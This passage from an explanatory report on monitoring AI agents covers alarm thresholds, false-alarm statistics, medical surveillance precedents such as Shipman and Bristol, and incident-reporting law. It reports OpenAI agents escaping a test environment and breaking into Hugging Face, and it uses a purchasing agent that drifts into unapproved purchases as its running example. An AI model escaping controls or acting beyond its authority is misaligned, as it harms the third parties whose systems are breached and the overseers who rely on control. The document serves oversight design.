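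Suppose the purchasing agent is about to order a custom-made part for $5,000, which the supplier will not take back. Holding the order for an hour while the manager looks at it costs about $10. If she doesn't want the part, the hold saves a net $4,990, so the threshold for holding the order is a 10/5,000, or 0.2%, chance that she doesn't want it. The monitor should hold the order even if there is a 99% chance that she would approve.

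The threshold is this low because the monitor holds one order and lets the agent continue with the rest. If pausing the whole agent cost $2,000 and prevented $7,000 of harm, the threshold would be about 29%. Where possible, the monitor should therefore hold the irreversible action rather than stop all the work.

Nobody can estimate probabilities accurately enough to tell 0.2% from 0.5%. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule is more practical, such as asking the manager about every non-returnable order above $500. The rule also works for an agent whose departure rate has never changed.

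Timing matters more here than the exact threshold. The monitor has to act before the agent sends the order, so a review after the session, like OpenAI's, comes too late to stop it. Once the order has gone out, the monitor can prevent only later orders, so L falls and the threshold for a disruptive response rises again. A monitor that predicts points of no return is useful only if it gives its warning while someone can still intervene.

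A pause can do lasting damage too. If the monitor stops an agent halfway through a database migration, the data may be harder to repair than if the agent had finished. The company should decide beforehand when the monitor may stop the work and which steps the agent has to complete or reverse first.

### A thousand agents

Even if a monitor raises only one false alarm every 10,000 actions, a company with 1,000 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, will get about 50 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take up one person's whole working day.

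Suppose one of the thousand agents starts to drift each day. Then only about 1 alarm in 51 (2%) is true, and asking about every alarm, at $50 each, costs more than it saves.

Raising the average run length to 500,000 actions would cut false alarms to one a day, so about half of all alarms would be true. With the purchasing agent's scores, this would lengthen the detection delay by only (ln 50)/0.02674, or about 146 actions. An agent that takes 500 actions a day takes that many in seven hours.

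A quick second check can also help. If a model reviews each alarm and dismisses 90% of the false ones but only 10% of the true ones, 5 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a day reach the manager. About 15% of the alarms she reads are then real, which is enough to justify a question. This assumes the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes, it will dismiss fewer of the false alarms.

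A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose a warning costs $50 to send, could prevent $1,000 of harm, and has probability p of being true. If the manager acts on a share a of the true warnings, sending one is worthwhile only when p > 50/(1,000a). The threshold is 5% if she acts on every true warning. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people blocked 17% of dangerous commands at first and 5% later. If the manager became as inattentive as they were, the threshold would rise to 29% and then to 100%, at which point no warning would be worth sending.

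Health regulators have a similar problem on a larger scale. Spiegelhalter and Grigg (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, consider how to monitor more than 200,000 indicators at once. One standard method for such cases limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. A program ranks the agents by how unlikely each record would be if the agent were sound. It then flags the k most unusual agents if the kth agent's record has a probability of at most k × q/N, where N is the number of agents and q is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 1,000 agents and q = 10%, a lone suspect is flagged only if its record has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. If ten agents look suspicious on the same day, 1 in 1,000 is enough for each.

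**Pooling the alarms gives people less to read and can reveal a common cause.** When thirty agents start buying from the same unlisted shop after a software update, the manager needs only one message listing all thirty. If the company expects 50 independent false alarms a day, the daily total will stay between about 36 and 64 on most days. A total of 90 suggests that something has changed for many agents, even if none of their records is convincing alone.

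Pooling messages into one summary delays the urgent ones. The monitor should use a summary only for notes and routine questions, and send anything about an irreversible action immediately.

### What monitoring might have caught in medicine

Records of patients' deaths offer a rare chance to test such monitoring on real harm that went on for years. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied one method to deaths of babies after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients. Shipman was sentenced to life for 15 murders and probably killed more than 200 other people (Thomas, *Could maths have caught Shipman?*).

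Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, adds up the same kind of scores as a CUSUM but doesn't reset the total to zero. It has an upper boundary for an alarm and a lower one for accepting that nothing is wrong. If we allow 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the boundaries are ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

Risk adjustment makes each score depend on how ill the patient was. If a patient's expected risk of dying is r, and the test looks for a doubling of the odds, a death scores ln[2/(1 + r)] and a survival scores −ln(1 + r):

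| Expected risk | Death | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 20% | +0.51 | −0.18 |

A surgeon who takes on difficult cases therefore gets more credit for each survivor and less blame for each death.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, several years before the period covered by the later inquiry ended in 1995. A monitor would have needed the register to know how many deaths to expect at Bristol, because it showed how babies fared at other hospitals.

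A monitor would have raised the alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The police arrested him in 1998, so the warning would have come either thirteen years or one year before his arrest.

These reconstructions were made by people who already knew where to look. They show that the records contained a signal, but not that anyone would have acted on it. In Bristol, an anaesthetist had warned colleagues about the death rates years before the operations stopped.

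*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* later tested the method with no known problem to find, using 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. In 83 hospital-years, the method raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five at two. The method roughly matched the official judgement, but the comparison can't show whether the additional alert was a false alarm or a problem the state had missed.

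**Charts that flagged Shipman would also have put innocent doctors under suspicion.** In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) tested CUSUM charts for the public inquiry into Shipman's crimes, using deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. They chose thresholds by calculating the chances of false and successful detection. With the threshold set to detect a rise of four standard deviations, the charts flagged Shipman and eleven others. Later work suggested that such high death rates could have an innocent explanation, because some doctors look after many patients in nursing homes.

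If Shipman was the only murderer among the twelve doctors flagged, each flagged doctor had about an 8% chance of being a murderer. By the cost rule, that justifies a discreet look at the records, which takes little effort and could save lives, but not a suspension or a public accusation. If the same share of 30,000 doctors were flagged by mistake, there would be about 330 investigations.

The charts could also miss murderers. In a similar pilot in Northern Ireland, 22.5% of practices merged or split over five years and dropped out of the monitoring. Shipman moved to a new practice in the early 1990s. An agent's record can also end when a company replaces the model or gives the agent a new account, so the monitor should tie the record to the job as well as the account.

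The case of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk shows what can happen when people treat an alarm as proof of guilt. At her trial for murdering patients, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths during her shifts at 1 in 342 million. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022), the correct figure may have been 1 in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010. At 1 in 25, a hospital with a hundred nurses should expect about four such records by chance. Even if 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the probability of so many deaths if she was innocent, which is different from the probability that she was innocent given the deaths.

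The Royal Statistical Society's report adds that shift patterns can mislead. If more deaths occur in the morning, nurses who usually work mornings will have more deaths on their shifts. Similarly, an agent that handles urgent orders will have more departures than one that restocks gloves. Before the monitor accuses an agent, someone should check what work that agent was given.

### When a legal duty to report begins

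Regulators have to specify when a company must stop investigating and tell someone. Three recent rules start the clock at different moments.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Can small incidents add up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC rule on cyber incidents | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Yes, if they are related |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No express rule |
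| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No express rule |

**The SEC's deadline for disclosing a cybersecurity incident starts when the company decides the incident is material.** The rule took effect in December 2023, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*, and under it an incident can be a series of related unauthorised occurrences. If the same attacker breaks in twenty times and takes a little data each time, the company has to judge the twenty break-ins together. The SEC's first draft would have required companies to add up unrelated incidents as well.

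According to LexBlog, the four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. A company could therefore postpone the report by postponing the decision, so the SEC also requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay". The rule may not last, because five trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind or narrow it (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

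**The AI Act's reporting deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident.** Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or education. They must report a serious incident once they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between it and their system, and no later than the deadlines in the table. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The rule would not cover an ordinary purchasing agent.

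The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but a law the EU published that July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025.

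**SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it defines incidents narrowly.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk that materialises. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

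In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A month later, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in near misses. Under the cost rule, the threshold should be low enough to require a report before anyone dies, because a confidential report is a small burden compared with the harm it might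 prevent.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Neither proposal was law in November 2026. More reports would mean more false alarms for the state to sort through. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of the law, lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

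None of these reporting clocks fits slow drift well. The purchasing agent's fifteen purchases from the "usual supplier" became a violation only as a series, so nobody could have discovered it on the day of the first purchase. If the clock starts when the company decides that the series is a violation, an alarm can go unread for months before the clock starts. If it starts with the first suspicious order, the monitor has to report before there is enough evidence of a violation.

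The manager can set two deadlines instead. The monitor tells her about an alarm the same day, and she decides within five working days whether the departures amount to a violation. If she doesn't, the question goes to her superior. Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later, and the monitor can do the same. It might first report only that purchases from one unlisted shop have reached fifteen and seem to go back to month one, and that it has not yet checked whether anyone approved them.
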